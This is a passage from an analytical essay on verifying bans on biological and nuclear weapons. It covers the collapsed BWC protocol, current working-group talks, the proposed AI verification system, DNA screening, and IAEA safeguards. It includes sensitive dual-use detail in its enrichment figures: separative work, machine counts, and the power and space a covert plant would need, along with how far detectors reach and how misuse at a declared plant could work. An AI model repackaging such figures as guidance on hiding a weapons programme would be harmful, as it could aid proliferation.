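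UNSCOM could never complete the account, and this later did harm. Iraq said it had destroyed its agents in 1991 but had few records to prove this, so inspectors used the missing medium to estimate how much Iraq might have made. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres of anthrax but that UNSCOM estimated it could have produced 25,000. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992. The missing medium was excellent evidence that Iraq had once made biological weapons but poor evidence that it still had any.

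### Twenty-one measures and a protocol

By the time of UNSCOM's breakthrough, governments were already trying to add verification to the Convention. In 1991 its members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study only the scientific and technical side of the question. In 1992 and 1993 the group assessed 21 possible measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as declarations, satellite pictures, and surveys of scientific publications and trade. Others needed people on site to look at equipment, audit records, interview staff, take samples or examine workers' medical histories. VEREX concluded that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying, but that a combination could raise confidence that it was.

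British officials tested this with practice inspections at pharmaceutical sites, and Dutch and Canadian officials ran one at a large vaccine plant. The results on secrecy were encouraging, since managers could generally answer questions without revealing their processes. But the hosts were honest companies helping friendly governments, and nobody tested whether inspectors would notice a plant that was hiding something.

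The BWC Ad Hoc Group began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995. Two years later, diplomats still had not agreed on the deadline for a state's first declaration, the future organisation that would receive it, or the word "verification" in the protocol's name. All three were in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, in a text on declarations (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997).

The chairman produced a complete draft in the spring of 2001. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, their vaccine plants and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have made occasional visits to declared sites, chosen partly at random, and resolved questions about declarations. Any member could have asked for an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or facility. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft.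 He said it would not improve his government's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter cheats, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In December the United States tried to end the group's mandate.

### Objections about science and objections about interests

Mahley called the protocol both too weak and too intrusive, and both complaints could have been right. A two-day visit may be long enough to expose a valuable process but too short to clear a factory of suspicion. Only the complaint about weakness concerns whether verification is possible.

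One technical difficulty was that a guilty government would leave its weapons plant off the declaration, so visits to declared sites would reach only innocent ones. The protocol's supporters replied, with good reason, that visits would still make cheating harder, because a legitimate factory makes the best cover, as Biopreparat shows. If visits made declared factories too risky, a cheat would have to move to an undeclared site. Declarations would not reveal that site, but if it were found by other means, the failure to declare a large fermentation plant there would itself be a breach, whatever the plant was making.

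Clean equipment posed a harder problem. Vaccine makers routinely sterilise their vessels between batches, so an inspector who arrives after several days' notice will find clean equipment whether or not the plant has made weapons. Supporters of inspection pointed to evidence that is harder to remove, such as purchase ledgers, batch records, waste, animal houses, and inconsistencies between staff interviewed separately. Iraq partly supports their argument, because inspectors at al-Hakam learned far more from invoices than from fermenters. Yet UNSCOM needed four years and powers far beyond anything in the draft, so the example is weak evidence that an occasional visit would have been enough.

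The third worry was that sampling would cause false alarms. Anthrax bacteria live in soil in many countries, and a vaccine plant may contain the same organism that an inspector fears, so a positive test would start a dispute without resolving it. Negotiators responded mainly by allowing sampling in investigations but not in routine visits. This lowered the risk of disputes over the visits, but also the chance that they would find anything.

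The remaining disputes would have arisen even with a perfect detector. Daley lists three of them as reasons for the protocol's failure: commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. American drug companies opposed random visits because a strain or fermentation recipe can be very valuable, and a visitor might learn it from a swab. Russian inspectors had already toured American pharmaceutical plants during the mutual visits of the early 1990s, which the industry had disliked.

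The dispute over biodefence became clearer within weeks of the rejection, when *The New York Times* reported on 4 September 2001 that American agencies had been running secret projects they regarded as defensive. In one, the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. Another, the BACUS experiment, involved assembling a small production plant from commercially available equipment. American lawyers had judged the projects legal. If Iran had run the same projects, Washington would probably have called them a weapons programme, and an inspector would have had trouble explaining how the American projects differed.

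Export controls divided the talks along different lines. The Australia Group, made up mostly of Western suppliers, coordinates restrictions on the sale of dangerous organisms and equipment. Iran, China, Cuba and others argued that members of the Convention in good standing should not face these restrictions, and cited Article X, which promises cooperation in peaceful biology. The suppliers refused to give up control over their own exports. Because the negotiation needed consensus, this dispute could block a protocol just as a scientific flaw could, even though it has no bearing on whether anyone can detect a weapons programme.

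The technical objections to the protocol were serious, and the draft's measures would probably have missed a careful state programme. A stronger protocol with more intrusive visits might have detected one, but the governments that called the task impossible had also resisted such visits.

### Back to the table

For the next two decades members met regularly but kept verification off the agenda. In December 2022 a review conference set up a working group on strengthening the Convention, with compliance and verification as one of its seven topics. The group works by consensus. According to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), its mandate calls for measures that support scientific and economic development while "avoiding any negative impacts", a demanding standard for an inspectorate.

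The group missed its December 2025 deadline. Russia then blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that should have received the group's report. By the end of the ninth session, on 21 August 2026, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft, including almost all the paragraphs on verification, according to Richard Guthrie's daily report for CBW Events, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

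The percentage overstates the progress made. Each agreed paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and the chairman had taken the most divisive questions out of the plenary debate so that delegates could make progress on the rest. Those questions included sanctions on trade and how far the new bodies would need consensus to act. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls, the subject of the export dispute in the 1990s, as still deeply contested. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the direction of the draft in recent sessions, while the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

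Agreement in December would also not bring inspectors. The draft would create two standing bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to promote cooperation, and another working group to discuss possible measures for compliance and verification. Governments would be roughly where they were in 1991, when they set up VEREX, though with three more decades of biology behind them. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already quietly suggesting that a different forum might work better. Guthrie's own suggestion, in CBW Events, was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons and so suits investigations of attacks, but would do nothing to verify what states develop in peacetime.

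### An AI system that everyone can trust

Donald Trump gave the talks an unexpected push on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Even mentioning verification was a notable change, because the United States had resisted it for a quarter-century. Several specialists sketched what such a system might do, including Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, saw the renewed attention as a chance to modernise the Convention.

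The administration published no plan. It sent an under-secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, to a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. UNODA's flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the opening question. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a veteran observer of these meetings, describes the event. DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains, investigate outbreaks and screen DNA orders. He did not mention verification until his last paragraph, and he did not connect it with AI. When someone from an NGO asked how one would test such a system and maintain confidence in it, the panel avoided the question. When the working group met again in August 2026, the only paper before it at the opening was from Iran, about attacks on medical facilities.

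Software that compares declarations with trade data, publications and satellite images could be useful, doing on a large scale what UNSCOM did with growth medium. UNSCOM's calculation, 39 tonnes divided by 200 kilograms, did not require AI. It was harder to obtain the sales records and then force Iraq to explain them, and states have given nobody the power to do either under the Convention. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI may improve how members collect and interpret information but cannot create a regime that they have not agreed to.

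### Orders for DNA, and what a genome can prove

Synthetic DNA is the most likely replacement for growth medium in such an account, if anything can replace it. Researchers can order a gene by sending its sequence to a company, which posts them the molecule. Many of these companies check orders against the genomes of dangerous organisms, and since 2009 the larger ones have had a consortium with common rules for doing so. SecureDNA, a non-profit project, has built a screening system that works on encrypted sequences, so customers don't have to reveal secret designs to whoever does the checking. This partly addresses the drug companies' old complaint.

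So far governments and companies have treated screening mainly as a way to keep dangerous material from criminals and terrorists. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise classes it as prevention, alongside the regulation of laboratories. To use screening for verification, suppliers would have to keep their order records and let an international body compare them with what each state had declared. If an undeclared laboratory had bought many genes from a dangerous virus, the state could then be asked to explain why. This would depend on the same conditions that made the Iraqi account work, and they look harder to meet here. A government can buy its own synthesis machines, or order a domestic supplier to withhold its records. It may not need synthetic DNA at all, since the Soviet and Iraqi programmes both made considerable progress with organisms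 found in nature.

DNA sequencing has improved so much since 2001 that an inspector can now tell a plant's declared vaccine strain from a close relative that should not be there, which partly answers the old objection about false alarms. Tracing a strain to its source is less certain. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in letters mailed in the United States in 2001 came from a flask at an American army laboratory, but a National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish this.

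Telling a weapon from a vaccine is even harder. In 2016 Jason Sahl and colleagues published anthrax genomes recovered from the tissue of two victims of the Sverdlovsk leak. They looked for signs of engineering, such as added drug resistance, and found none. The bacteria looked like an ordinary wild strain from Russia, and their closest relatives included a strain Soviet scientists had used as a live vaccine.

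## How little money, space and power a secret programme needs

The best evidence that secret programmes are small comes from uranium enrichment, which once needed one of the largest factories in the world and may now fit in a hall. The Soviet biological weapons programme was far too large to support the claim.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb, and a weapon normally needs about 90 per cent. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical but slightly heavier, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by weight. The wartime gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, pumped a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. A gas centrifuge spins the same gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall.

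R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, compared the wartime Oak Ridge plant with a centrifuge plant to show that enriching uranium for a bomb now takes far fewer people and much less space and power. The comparison comes from *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014), in a passage the blogger Milan reproduces in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. Oak Ridge had 12,000 workers at its wartime peak and covered 44 acres under a single roof. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant making enough uranium for one bomb a year would need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as 20 million dollars.

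### A thousand machines

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The unit expresses how much sorting a plant has done, given how much uranium went in and came out and how much uranium-235 each stream contained. It is not a unit of energy. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, explain the calculation, which goes back to the physicist Paul Dirac. Each kilogram of uranium has a value that depends on *x*, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

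V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

Separative work is the total value of the enriched product and the depleted waste, minus the total value of the uranium that went in.

Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, considered a plant that makes 25 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium a year from natural uranium. If the waste contains 0.32 per cent uranium-235, each kilogram of product takes about 190 separative work units (SWU), and 25 kilograms take 4,750. Pakistan's second centrifuge model, the P-2, does about 5 SWU a year, so the plant needs roughly 1,000 of them. At 200 watts each, they would draw 200 kilowatts, and they would occupy about 500 square metres, a little more than a basketball court. A cluster of several thousand AI chips would draw well over ten times as much power.

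This output falls slightly short of one significant quantity, because Habib's 25 kilograms of product contain only 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235. Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory lecture, says a full significant quantity requires about 5,360 SWU, which would take 1,000 P-2s about 13 months.

The number of machines depends heavily on their quality. Boyer puts the output of the centrifuges that Iran was running at Natanz at about 1 SWU a year each, and at that rate the same plant would need more than 5,000. The number also depends on the starting material. If the operators start with uranium already enriched to 4.4 per cent, a normal level for reactor fuel, Habib's figure drops from 1,000 machines to about 300. The smaller plant would be easier to hide, but the state would usually have to take that uranium from stocks that the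 IAEA measures.

A much older calculation, secret at the time, gives similar figures. In *Nth Power Evaluation*, Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964), at Oak Ridge, studied how hard it would be for another country to get a bomb using centrifuges. They expected a plant with twice the output of Habib's to draw between 0.5 and 8.4 megawatts, depending on the machine, and to cover at most three-quarters of an acre, or about 3,000 square metres. Doubling Habib's figures gives 0.4 megawatts and 1,000 square metres.

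The two estimates of cost are much further apart. Levin and colleagues put one version of their plant at 43.5 million dollars to build and 4.5 million a year to run. The building cost is roughly 330 million in 2014 prices, more than 16 times Kemp's 20 million. Some of the difference arises because their plant would produce more, and because their 1964 study also covered the supporting plants that prepare the gas and turn the enriched uranium into metal parts. They expected better centrifuges to cut the costs by as much as three-quarters. Even so, Kemp's figure is probably best read as a minimum for the enrichment hall alone. The higher figure would not deter many governments either, since it would buy only a few modern fighter aircraft.

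The comparison with Oak Ridge also exaggerates the centrifuge's advantage. The Americans built Oak Ridge to make far more than one bomb's worth of uranium a year, using the first equipment of its kind. Habib cites about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU for gaseous diffusion, while his 1,000 centrifuges would use about 350 per SWU. A diffusion plant with the same small output would therefore average about 1.4 megawatts, seven times as much as the centrifuges but far less than Detroit's consumption. The best modern centrifuges are more efficient, and Boyer puts their advantage over diffusion at fiftyfold.

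### What a detector could pick up

A plant this small leaves weak signatures, and heat is the clearest example. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, concluded that commercial satellites could detect large diffusion plants at work. Wood and colleagues report that such plants use about 10,000 watts per square metre, while a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160, much the same as a catering business. They consider a typical centrifuge plant impossible to find by infrared imaging. Habib's plant would use 400 watts per square metre, a twenty-fifth of the diffusion figure. Bernstein, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, found that satellite heat images were too easy to defeat to be the only check, even on very large plants, although they might give inspectors a reason to visit.

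Ordinary photographs are not much more useful. Levin and colleagues thought nobody would notice a small centrifuge plant in an industrial district. Habib points out that satellite pictures of Pakistan's enrichment site at Kahuta show its production areas clearly, but analysts already knew where Kahuta was.

Habib proposed detecting centrifuges by the magnetic fields of their motors. The motors run on alternating current, which produces a faint field at a characteristic frequency. He built a simple model of the field, checked it against a small computer fan, and compared the expected signal with the background noise, most of which comes from lightning. He found that a detector might pick up 1,000 unshielded machines from 1 to 2.1 kilometres away, depending on the noise. Metal casings around the motors would reduce this to at most 150 metres. He also tested in the laboratory whether a motor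 and frequency converter left traces in the power supply. The noise on the line rose, but he found no clear signal at the motor's frequency.

A bigger centrifuge plant would hardly be easier to detect by its field. The machines do not run in step, so their fields partly cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of their number. The field also weakens with the cube of the distance, so the detection range grows with the sixth root of the number of machines. Ten times as many centrifuges would extend the range by about half, and a state would have to install 64 times as many to double it.

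Centrifuge plants also leak very little. The gas inside most of the pipes is below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in rather than uranium leaking out. Wood and colleagues estimate that what does escape can be detected from no more than a few kilometres away.

At these ranges, a detector can check a suspected building but cannot search a whole country. A detector with a 2-kilometre range covers about 12.6 square kilometres, so covering Iran would take about 130,000 of them. An opposition group was the first to point to Iran's site at Natanz.

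Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, suggested looking for the conversion plant instead of the centrifuge plant. Centrifuges need uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and a state that wants to avoid the monitored supply has to make its own. In the conversion plant, the gas is above atmospheric pressure and some of it escapes. It reacts with moisture in the air to form fine particles of uranyl fluoride. Natural dust also contains uranium, but usually as an oxide, so a sensitive enough test could tell the two apart.

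Kemp modelled a conversion plant just large enough to supply one bomb a year, leaking about 10 grams a day in central Texas winter weather. At 200 to 300 kilometres from the plant, the leaked compound would make up about one part in a billion of the particles in city air. Many laboratory methods can detect other substances at that concentration. If one of them worked for this compound, a few dozen air samplers might in principle cover a country that would take 130,000 magnetic sensors to monitor.

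Kemp lists three assumptions behind the estimate: that the leak rate is realistic, that no lawful conversion plant nearby confuses the result, and that someone can develop a suitable test. His later work weakened the first. He had taken his leak rate, about 240 grams of uranium for every tonne processed, from a single American plant of the 1960s. *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* (Kemp 2010) gives measurements from three commercial plants, which lost 16.45, 3.65 and 0.11 grams per tonne. The lowest figure comes from a French plant that carries out only the last stage of the process. The highest comes from an American plant that regulators had investigated several times for excessive releases, and it is still about 15 times lower than the rate in the model. Even at that highest rate, the air at any given distance would hold about a fifteenth as much of the compound as the model predicts,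 so a sampler would have to be much closer or much more sensitive. Beginners working in secret might run a dirtier plant than an experienced company does, and an accident could release thousands of times more than routine leaks, but a verification system could not rely on either.

### Who could build one

Kemp argues that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled goods. The machine dates from the 1960s and has not become harder to make, while factories, design tools and access to information have improved almost everywhere. States' ability to make the machine was therefore bound to catch up with what it requires, and he thinks this happened in the 1970s and 1980s.

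Kemp supports this with a historical study of 21 centrifuge programmes, which he describes in an interview with MIT News, *3 Questions*. He and his colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with few technical and human resources, arguably no more than "many or most of today's developing countries" could muster. Kemp still sees some use for export controls, because they slow the spread of better centrifuges and obstruct other routes to a bomb, but he concludes that governments should put more effort into addressing why states want nuclear weapons.

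The 14 cases support a narrower claim. These countries obtained centrifuges, but most went no further, and some, such as Italy and Sweden, had advanced industries. Making a few centrifuges spin in a laboratory is much easier than running 1,000 of them for a year, and doing that in secret without outside help is harder still.

Levin and colleagues had been more cautious in 1964. They sorted countries into three groups by industrial strength. The strongest could build a centrifuge plant without help, while the middle group would probably have to import some of the equipment. The weakest would have to buy ready-made centrifuges and hire foreign advisers, and they could probably not keep the plant completely secret. Levin and colleagues also judged the original machine designed by Gernot Zippe, the Austrian engineer whose work in Soviet captivity made centrifuges practical, too feeble even for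 a small plant. So almost anyone may be able to build the simplest centrifuge, but it may still be a poor way to make a bomb.

Kemp can correctly reply that many countries have moved up a group since 1964. Another finding from the study has held up better. Levin and colleagues thought adequate inspection would probably rule out a secret plant in a country with no uranium ore of its own. Habib's plant needs only about six tonnes of natural uranium a year, roughly 3 per cent of what one large power reactor uses, but its operators still have to obtain that uranium and convert it.

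### Skill, and what it takes to acquire it

A programme that has the uranium and cheap equipment can still be expensive, because its staff also need what sociologists of science call tacit knowledge, which is skill that nobody has put into words and that perhaps nobody can. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of it as knowledge that people cannot store or pass on by "entirely impersonal means". For example, a blueprint may give a rotor's dimensions but not convey the sound it makes when it is about to fail.

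The cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, is a standard example. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers about it in the 1930s, but according to the CIA's *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, only people who had already built one managed to build another somewhere else. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate. The article also notes that what counts as tacit changes over time. This gives Kemp part of his answer, because a skill that once took an apprenticeship may later be built into the machine tool.

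If the objection is right, secret programmes should take years longer than their budgets suggest, and they should often fail. Libya's programme was slow, and it failed. Braut-Hegghammer (2016) drew on archives and fieldwork in Iraq and Libya for *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*. She found that Libyan scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s with "zero results". The government spent enormous sums on equipment, but staff left some of it in boxes because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it, and nobody knew how to repair what broke. Scientists often failed to turn up for work, and the regime could not easily dismiss them because it had so few. Libya later bought parts and blueprints from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, but it still had no bomb when it gave up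 the programme in 2003.

Iraq did better, but only after it got help. Wood and colleagues date its secret centrifuge programme to the summer of 1987. It made little progress until several disaffected German engineers joined. The Iraqis then tested a modified European machine shortly before the Gulf War of January 1991. Iraq had also bought part of a German company, H+H Metalform, in 1987. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes how the firm went on to supply the programme with equipment, components and expertise. Braut-Hegghammer believes that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait.

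She blames management for much of the delay. Competing Iraqi agencies spent days in meetings accusing one another, and nobody wanted to give Saddam bad news. *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, a book by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, similarly argues that rulers in developing countries wreck their own nuclear projects by undermining the professionalism of the people working on them. Kemp agrees that bad management can hold a programme back. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own institutions, and he calls knowing how to run a research programme the part that is still hard. He and Hymans differ on how many states lack that ability. Kemp expects only a few to fail for this reason, while Hymans's argument covers far more countries.

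Slow progress helps verification only if somebody notices it. Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and parts in 1987, and its programme stayed secret for about 15 years. Libya's programme gave outsiders little to see for a decade because nothing worked. Purchases are more revealing, since a state that buys a stake in a foreign company leaves contracts, payments and employees who may talk. Kemp's argument is most worrying here, because a state that settled for a basic machine and made the parts itself would leave far fewer such traces. His historical cases show that this may be possible, although the secret programmes in Iraq, Libya and Iran all bought from abroad.

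### A germ plant in Nevada

Biological equipment is cheaper still. In 1999 and 2000, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency tested how much of it a small team could buy without attracting attention. The agency ran the experiment, called BACUS (Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures), at the Nevada Test Site. The team's plant made a harmless bacterium that behaves like anthrax in some respects.

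Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, the reporters who revealed the project, put its cost at about 1.6 million dollars in their book *Germs* (2001). That is less than a tenth of Kemp's minimum for a centrifuge plant. The purchases raised no suspicion. The agency also wanted to learn what signatures such a plant gives off, but the government has published little about what its instruments recorded.

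BACUS is good evidence that the building and equipment can be small, cheap and inconspicuous, but much weaker evidence about a whole weapons programme. The team had government money, access to expert advice and a guarded site, and nobody had to fear arrest. They also did not have to obtain a dangerous strain, handle it safely or turn it into a working weapon, which are the stages where we should expect trouble if the tacit-knowledge objection is right.

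### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo attempted all the stages. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, several trained scientists and, by some estimates, assets worth as much as a billion dollars. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and wanted weapons for it.

Aum's biological work failed. The group tried to produce botulinum toxin and then anthrax. It sprayed the anthrax from the roof of its building in the Kameido district of Tokyo in the summer of 1993. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Health officials had kept a sample from outside the building, and years later scientists identified the bacteria in it as a vaccine strain that does not cause the disease in people.

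Aum's chemical programme did kill people. By a common estimate it cost about 30 million dollars. Much of this went on a plant near Mount Fuji that was supposed to make sarin by the tonne but never worked properly, so Aum had to rely on much smaller batches. It used one in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, one of whom died years later. It used another on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and sending thousands to hospital.

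Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the group for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a report from the Center for a New American Security. They found that members had learned through repeated mistakes, which they could keep making because the police left them alone for so long. Money made up for some of the missing skill in chemistry but for almost none of it in biology. Aum's record partly supports the tacit-knowledge objection, but a programme that fell far short of its aims still produced enough sarin for two deadly attacks.

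The failures also left traces, as the objection predicts. People living near the Mount Fuji compound complained of fumes in July 1994, a few weeks after the Matsumoto attack. The police in Matsumoto were concentrating on a local man whose wife was in a coma from the gas. In November, police chemists found a by-product of sarin in soil from near the compound. The newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported this on 1 January 1995, and Aum hurriedly hid the evidence and disguised its plant as a place of worship. The police were wary of acting against a legally recognised religion. They eventually planned a raid for 22 March, but Aum expected one and attacked the subway two days earlier.

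Japan's police had complaints from residents, a chemical trace and a location, and they still took about four months to act on the soil sample. An international inspectorate looking for a state programme would be in a worse position, because residents would complain about fumes to officials of the government that ran the plant, and foreign inspectors could not collect soil at the fence without that government's permission.

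## Undeclared nuclear sites: how they were found, and how late

A government that wants material for a bomb can cheat on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in three ways. It can divert declared material from a store or a production line. It can misuse a declared plant, for example by enriching uranium further than it told inspectors it would. Or it can build a secret plant. The pessimistic argument that secret work will probably escape detection is much stronger for secret plants than for diversion or misuse, where inspectors at least know where to look.

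### Cheating at a plant that inspectors visit

The IAEA guards against diversion mainly by material accounting. At an enrichment plant, inspectors weigh the cylinders of uranium hexafluoride entering and leaving, measure the enrichment of their contents, and compare the results with the operator's books. According to Boyer, they can weigh a cylinder to within 1 to 5 kilograms, and a full cylinder of product holds about 2.5 tonnes. Portable instruments measure enrichment with an error of 5 to 25 per cent, and laboratory analysis can reduce the error to between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. The agency aims to detect the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium within a year, or 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium within a month.

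Small measurement errors add up in a large enrichment plant. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) uses the example of a commercial plant that does 4 million separative work units a year, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors. The plant would make about 45 tonnes of 5 per cent enriched uranium a month, and a year's output would contain about 27 tonnes of uranium-235. If every measurement erred in the same direction by 0.1 per cent, the books could be wrong by 27 kilograms of uranium-235 a year. At 0.5 per cent the error would be 135 kilograms, nearly twice the amount the agency wants to detect. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has moved a cylinder.

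Misuse could produce far more. The plant in this example has eight units, each with about a hundred times the capacity of the hidden plant that Habib considered. Goldston and colleagues calculated that the plant could yield 17 significant quantities a month if the operators reconfigured one unit to make weapons-grade uranium and kept the other seven making reactor-grade feed for it. That figure assumes that ten days' output of enriched uranium is already in stock, and it falls to 12 without that stock. Neither figure includes the time needed to convert the unit. The rate is so high because most of the enrichment work has already been done on the feed. Making one significant quantity from uranium enriched to 5 per cent takes only about 1,200 SWU, less than a quarter of what natural uranium needs. Goldston and colleagues used round numbers throughout and call the results "no more than a guide".

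Even if 17 bombs' worth of material a month is only a rough estimate, the agency's one-month detection goal looks slow. Inspectors who met it exactly might not discover the misuse until the operators had made that much.

The IAEA can react faster by making unannounced visits and by leaving instruments in place. Boyer reports that an operator must admit inspectors to the centrifuge hall within two hours of a request, and that smaller plants can expect 4 to 12 unannounced visits a year. Monitors attached to pipes can measure the enrichment of the gas inside from its gamma rays, pressure and temperature, and the agency was starting to install them in 2016. Goldston and colleagues propose adding continuous data from the plant's scales, automatic checks on each cylinder, and flow meters under IAEA seal, since the scales belong to the operator. They warn that false alarms would have to be extraordinarily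 rare, because units stop for ordinary maintenance and sending inspectors every time would exhaust both sides. In *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Walker and Goldston (2017) later simulated misuse over time and found that timely detection was still a challenge, but that such instruments could make it easier.

A case in Iran suggests that inspecting declared plants can work. In January 2023 inspectors made an unannounced visit to the underground plant at Fordow and found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without telling them. Samples taken there contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, although Iran had declared a maximum of 60. Iran blamed an unintended fluctuation, and the agency later found nothing to contradict this. Whatever the cause, inspectors had detected both the undeclared change and the unexpected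 enrichment. A government that misuses a declared plant is unlikely to keep it secret for long, so its best hope is to finish before anyone can respond.

### Iraq and the buildings next door

Seals, scales and pipe monitors work only at plants that a country has declared. To rule out undeclared plants, inspectors have to check that the declaration is complete, even though the country has thousands of buildings they will never enter.

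Until 1991 the IAEA hardly looked for undeclared nuclear sites. Its agreements with states covered all their nuclear material, declared or not, but in practice inspectors checked what states had reported. In Iraq, they visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre, south-east of Baghdad, about twice a year to check the fuel for its research reactors.

Iraq began a secret enrichment programme in 1982, the year after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. Its main method used huge magnets to separate uranium isotopes, as the Americans had done at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. Iraq added a centrifuge project in 1987. Some of the research took place at the Tuwaitha nuclear site, in buildings close to those the inspectors visited. The inspectors had no routine right to enter these buildings and did not ask to.

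In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors confirmed that all of Iraq's declared nuclear fuel was in place. But Iraq was preparing to extract the highly enriched uranium from that fuel for a single bomb. American bombing ended the work in January 1991, and Iraq admitted the plan only in 1995. The inspectors had accounted for the declared material without discovering Iraq's secret plants or its intentions.

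Foreign intelligence agencies had done little better. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), an official American study of the air campaign, records that planners had two nuclear targets on their list when the bombing began. After the war, inspectors found more than twenty sites. Analysts had been watching for centrifuges. They had not expected anyone to revive enrichment with magnets, which the United States had abandoned decades before, so they were not looking for signs of it, such as its enormous power use.

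In the spring of 1991 an Iraqi engineer defected and told the Americans about Iraq's programme to enrich uranium using magnets. IAEA inspectors now knew what to look for, and the ceasefire terms imposed after Iraq's defeat let them go wherever they wanted. On 28 June a team reached a military base near Fallujah as lorries were leaving by another gate. Soldiers fired into the air, but the inspectors photographed the lorries and the magnet parts on them. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme on 7 July.

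### What the IAEA changed

In February 1992 the agency's board confirmed that it could demand a "special inspection" at an undeclared place. It also changed how early states must report new plants. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, states originally had to submit a plant's design only about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The new rule, modified Code 3.1, requires them to submit it as soon as they decide to build. An undeclared plant therefore became a breach even when half-finished, and inspectors no longer had to show that uranium had entered the building.

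North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. In 1992 inspectors wiped surfaces in its laboratory with cloths, and the particles they collected indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs showed two sites that might hold waste from the separation, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of them. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the treaty. The agency has not publicly demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state since then, so this power, like the challenge inspection for chemical weapons, has gone largely unused.

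Swipe sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, was more successful. Handling uranium or plutonium scatters microscopic particles that settle on floors, pipes and ventilation grilles. A laboratory can pick out a single particle, measure its mix of isotopes and tell whether it came from enriched uranium. Cleaning rarely removes every particle, and traces can last for years. Boyer notes in his lecture that inspectors have to know where to swipe and that old contamination can mislead them. Both problems arose in Iran. In 2003 samples revealed highly enriched uranium at Natanz, which disproved Iran's claim that it had made its centrifuges without foreign help. Much of the contamination turned out to have come from Pakistan on second-hand parts, so it was poor evidence that Iran had enriched uranium to that level itself.

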